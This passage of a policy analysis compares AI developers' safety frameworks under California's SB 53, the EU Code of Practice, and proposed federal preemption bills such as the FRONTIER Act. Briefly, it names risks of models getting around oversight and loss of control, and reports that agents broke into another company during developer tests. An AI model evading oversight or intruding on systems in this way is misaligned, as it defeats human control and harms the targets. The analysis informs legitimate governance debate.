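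OpenAI may also have defined internal use too narrowly. It applies its process to internal models "in some cases" and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight, which SB 53 gives as one example of a risk from internal use. The law also covers other risks, such as an employee using an unreleased model to help build a weapon, that this part of the framework leaves out.

### Which OpenAI promises California can enforce

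OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level appears only in the Preparedness Framework. If the Frontier Governance Framework is OpenAI's whole framework under SB 53, the Attorney General cannot seek a penalty against OpenAI for breaking that promise alone. The same applies to the safeguards against misalignment that the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint is mainly about, at least for models released since May.

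The Attorney General could argue that the two documents form one framework. OpenAI writes that they "together describe" its practices, and the newer one refers readers to an appendix of the older one for who makes decisions. OpenAI has also defended its system cards by pointing to the Preparedness Framework. Relying on that framework as evidence of compliance would make it awkward for the company to deny that the framework's promises count.

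Still, OpenAI has named one document as its framework for California and described the other as going beyond the law in places. A court could reasonably accept that distinction. Even so, OpenAI could violate SB 53's separate ban on misleading statements by falsely claiming to have kept a Preparedness Framework promise about catastrophic risk.

### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

In December 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the state and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and sabotage by AI or loss of control over it. Like OpenAI's, it sorts capabilities into tiers, and it also describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents.

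SB 53 includes cyberattacks among its catastrophic risks, but Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, has no separate threshold for them. The document Anthropic wrote to comply with the law therefore covers cyberattacks more broadly than the policy does.

The voluntary policy contains the commitments that outsiders discuss most, including the public Risk Reports and the limited promises to delay a highly capable model. If Anthropic missed the deadline for a Risk Report, it would break its own policy but not necessarily California law. A separate compliance document makes it easier for a company to set ambitious goals in its voluntary policy, since missing one is less likely to lead to a fine. But readers then have to check which document contains a promise before they can tell whether the state can enforce it.

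### Signing the EU Code or taking another route

The European Commission published its first list of signatories to the Code of Practice in August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

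Meta must still comply with the Act despite refusing to sign the Code. Under Article 55, if the provider of a model with systemic risk does not follow an approved code or a harmonised European standard, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its own measures with the Code and explain any gaps. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, because the Commission will know less about how they comply.

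If Meta offered a model with systemic risk in the EU and relied on its own Advanced AI Scaling Framework, it would still have to explain how it deals with systemic risks outside that framework, such as large-scale manipulation. It could use different tests from those in the Code, but would have to persuade the Commission that they were adequate.

A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but signing does not prove that it has complied. The Commission can still investigate whether the company carried out the measures. The main benefit of signing is that the company knows in advance which measures the Commission will look for.

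### Federal incident rules in place of California's

California lets federal rules replace one part of SB 53, the duty to report critical safety incidents. Under section 22757.13(h), the Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as the substitute. The federal standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, though it does not have to require reports to California.

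Subdivision (i) lets a developer choose the federal standard by declaring its intention to the office. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's incident rules as long as it meets the federal standard. A developer that fails to meet that standard violates SB 53. A normally voluntary federal guidance document would therefore bind a developer that chose it, much as a company framework does. Under subdivision (j), the office must revoke a designation if the federal standard no longer meets the conditions.

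A federal standard would not replace SB 53's duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal use.

The office does not appear to have made any designation public by early December 2026, and it had little to designate. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary and notes that the congressional proposals for mandatory incident reporting have not become law.

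### Executive orders against state laws

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, created a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with laws that the administration considers "onerous" ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the whole programme is worth $42.5 billion and that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the administration's approach.

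A state law gives way to the Constitution, a federal statute or a regulation that a federal agency has the authority to adopt. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president therefore has no power to "eliminate" state laws by order. The task force can still ask a court to strike down a law, but it needs a legal ground other than the order.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the agency cannot preempt state law. The FTC's argument is weaker against California's SB 53, because publishing a safety report does not obviously conflict with any existing federal rule.

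The courts have not settled the matter. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it in May before any court ruled. That law was also much broader than the frontier safety laws, so even a ruling might have had little bearing on SB 53.

### Federal testing and the White House accord

Federal policy on the most capable models moved towards testing after Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump issued in June was weaker, setting up a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government access to models before release, as CSIS explains.

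The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These tests do not replace the transparency report that SB 53 requires at release. In that report, a large developer would probably have to mention CAISI's involvement, since CAISI seems to count as a third-party evaluator.

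The government has also used powers unrelated to safety reports. According to CSIS, it issued an export control directive on 12 June that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A developer could therefore publish everything California requires and still have to withdraw a model from some users.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and the government cannot enforce it in court, so it does not override state law or excuse a company from following that law. It would also be a poor candidate for designation by California without a written standard for reporting incidents.

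### Two federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It met opposition from House Democrats within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 23 July the two introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill they had developed from the same proposal.

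The table relies mainly on the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill, both from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The July bill distinguishes large from very large developers by revenue and by spending on AI.

| Provision | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Large developers publish and follow one | The same, with federal minimum requirements |
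| Report at release | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
| Incident report | To CAISI within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | To a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Internal use | Framework covers decisions on internal deployment | Large developers report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Outside checks | Licensed organizations audit large developers | Yearly audits for large developers; continuing assessment by a licensed organization for very large ones |
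| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| State duties overridden | Those in laws specifically aimed at AI model development, for three years | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| Status in early December 2026 | Draft, superseded by the July bill on frontier safety | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |

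The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would be stricter than state law in several respects. It would treat the theft of a frontier model's weights or the loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under the bill, although it does not define "loss of control".

The bill would also set a standard for safety itself, which SB 53 does not. A licensed organization would assess whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would be difficult because the organization would have to compare things as different as faster medical research and a small chance of mass death. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within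 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

A daily penalty would also give companies more reason to delay a launch rather than pay a fine. A company that released a model without a required report and took 30 days to publish one could owe $30 million under the FRONTIER Act, but at most $1 million under SB 53 if a court counted the omission as one violation.

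### Gaps that the FRONTIER Act could leave

The July bill could still leave some companies with fewer duties than they have now, because it defines large developers differently. To count as one, a company would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. Very large developers would need more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

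Suppose two companies have each trained a frontier model. The first has revenue of $600 million a year and has spent $700 million on AI development over three years, so it is a large developer in California but would not be one under the federal bill. If the bill overrode SB 53's duty to publish a framework, this company would no longer need one under either law. The second has revenue of $100 million a year and has spent $3 billion on AI. It has only the basic duties in California, but the federal bill would require a framework and a yearly audit.

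Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a federal framework. If the bill displaced state law immediately, California's framework duty could end before the federal one began, leaving another gap.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes federal legislation to create a national framework based on the emerging consensus in state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, raised a similar problem with this proposal, pointing out that many of the proposed duties depend on tests and qualified assessors that do not yet exist. If Congress removed state laws before these were available, there could be a period in which neither system worked. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was ready.

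The scope of the override is also unclear. Section 9(b) would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers, which could be read as leaving existing laws in force. But the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the clause would override. It lists no override for whistleblower protections, so California's would probably survive.

### A federal minimum that states can exceed

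On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws in force where they are more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

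A floor would solve the problem of the first company above, because California could still require it to publish a framework. But someone would have to decide which law is more protective, and that is not always obvious. Suppose the federal law required developers to report any theft of model weights within 15 days. New York requires a report within 72 hours, but only if the theft leads to death or injury. New York's deadline is shorter, but the federal law would cover more thefts.

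If a court compared the laws as a whole, it might have to discard one of them. If it compared them provision by provision, it could apply New York's deadline to thefts that cause injury and the federal deadline to all others. The second approach would protect the public better but would leave developers with two timetables. The full text of the revised bill was not yet public at the end of November, so it is unclear which approach Trahan intends.

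Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would override state laws only where they conflict with the federal act, as Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* explains. A company can usually meet two reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one, so the draft would probably leave most state reporting duties in place.

### The case for one national standard

Supporters of federal preemption argue that developers should not have to follow different rules in each state. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". Keith reported that Schruers said inconsistent rules are especially costly for smaller businesses and may drive some services out of a state.

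This argument applies better to state AI laws in general than to frontier safety reports. Schruers' example was conflicting rules on checking users' ages. The state frontier laws impose framework and audit duties only on large developers. These developers must duplicate some work, such as registering separately in New York and Illinois, but can largely use the same framework and transparency report everywhere.

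CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only a few concern frontier safety, so the estimate cannot show what the country would save by replacing SB 53.

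A stronger reason for federal law is that the federal government can do things a state cannot easily do. It has access to classified information about weapons, and a Commerce Department order could stop a dangerous model nationwide. A company confused by 50 different reporting systems might also spend time on paperwork when it should be containing an incident. But Congress could add a federal system for these reasons without preventing California from asking for more.

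### The case for keeping state laws

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, argues that states acted because Congress did not. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but opposes broad preemption. He said of the June draft's three-year freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The speed of change supports him. No developer had publicly reported that its agents had broken into another company during a test when California passed SB 53 in September 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did so within a year.

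States can also try different rules and compare the results. A federal law with its own audits would end the comparison between Illinois and California, but it would also extend audits to developers everywhere. CSIS wants Congress to learn from the state laws and then build a national framework on them.

Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said in May that preemption becomes harder as states adopt more laws (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)), so delay hurts those who want a single standard. Michigan and Massachusetts are considering their own frontier bills, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his in Utah.

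Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. If it did, states would have less reason to go further, and companies would get most of the consistency they want. California already has a way to remove one remaining overlap, by designating the federal incident rules as equivalent to its own.

### Prospects for a federal law

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It competes with other proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

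Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To enact a law, they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber (290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate). Trump has favoured voluntary measures and limits on state regulation, so he might veto a bill that protected stronger state laws. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive.

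If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce the bill again. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027.
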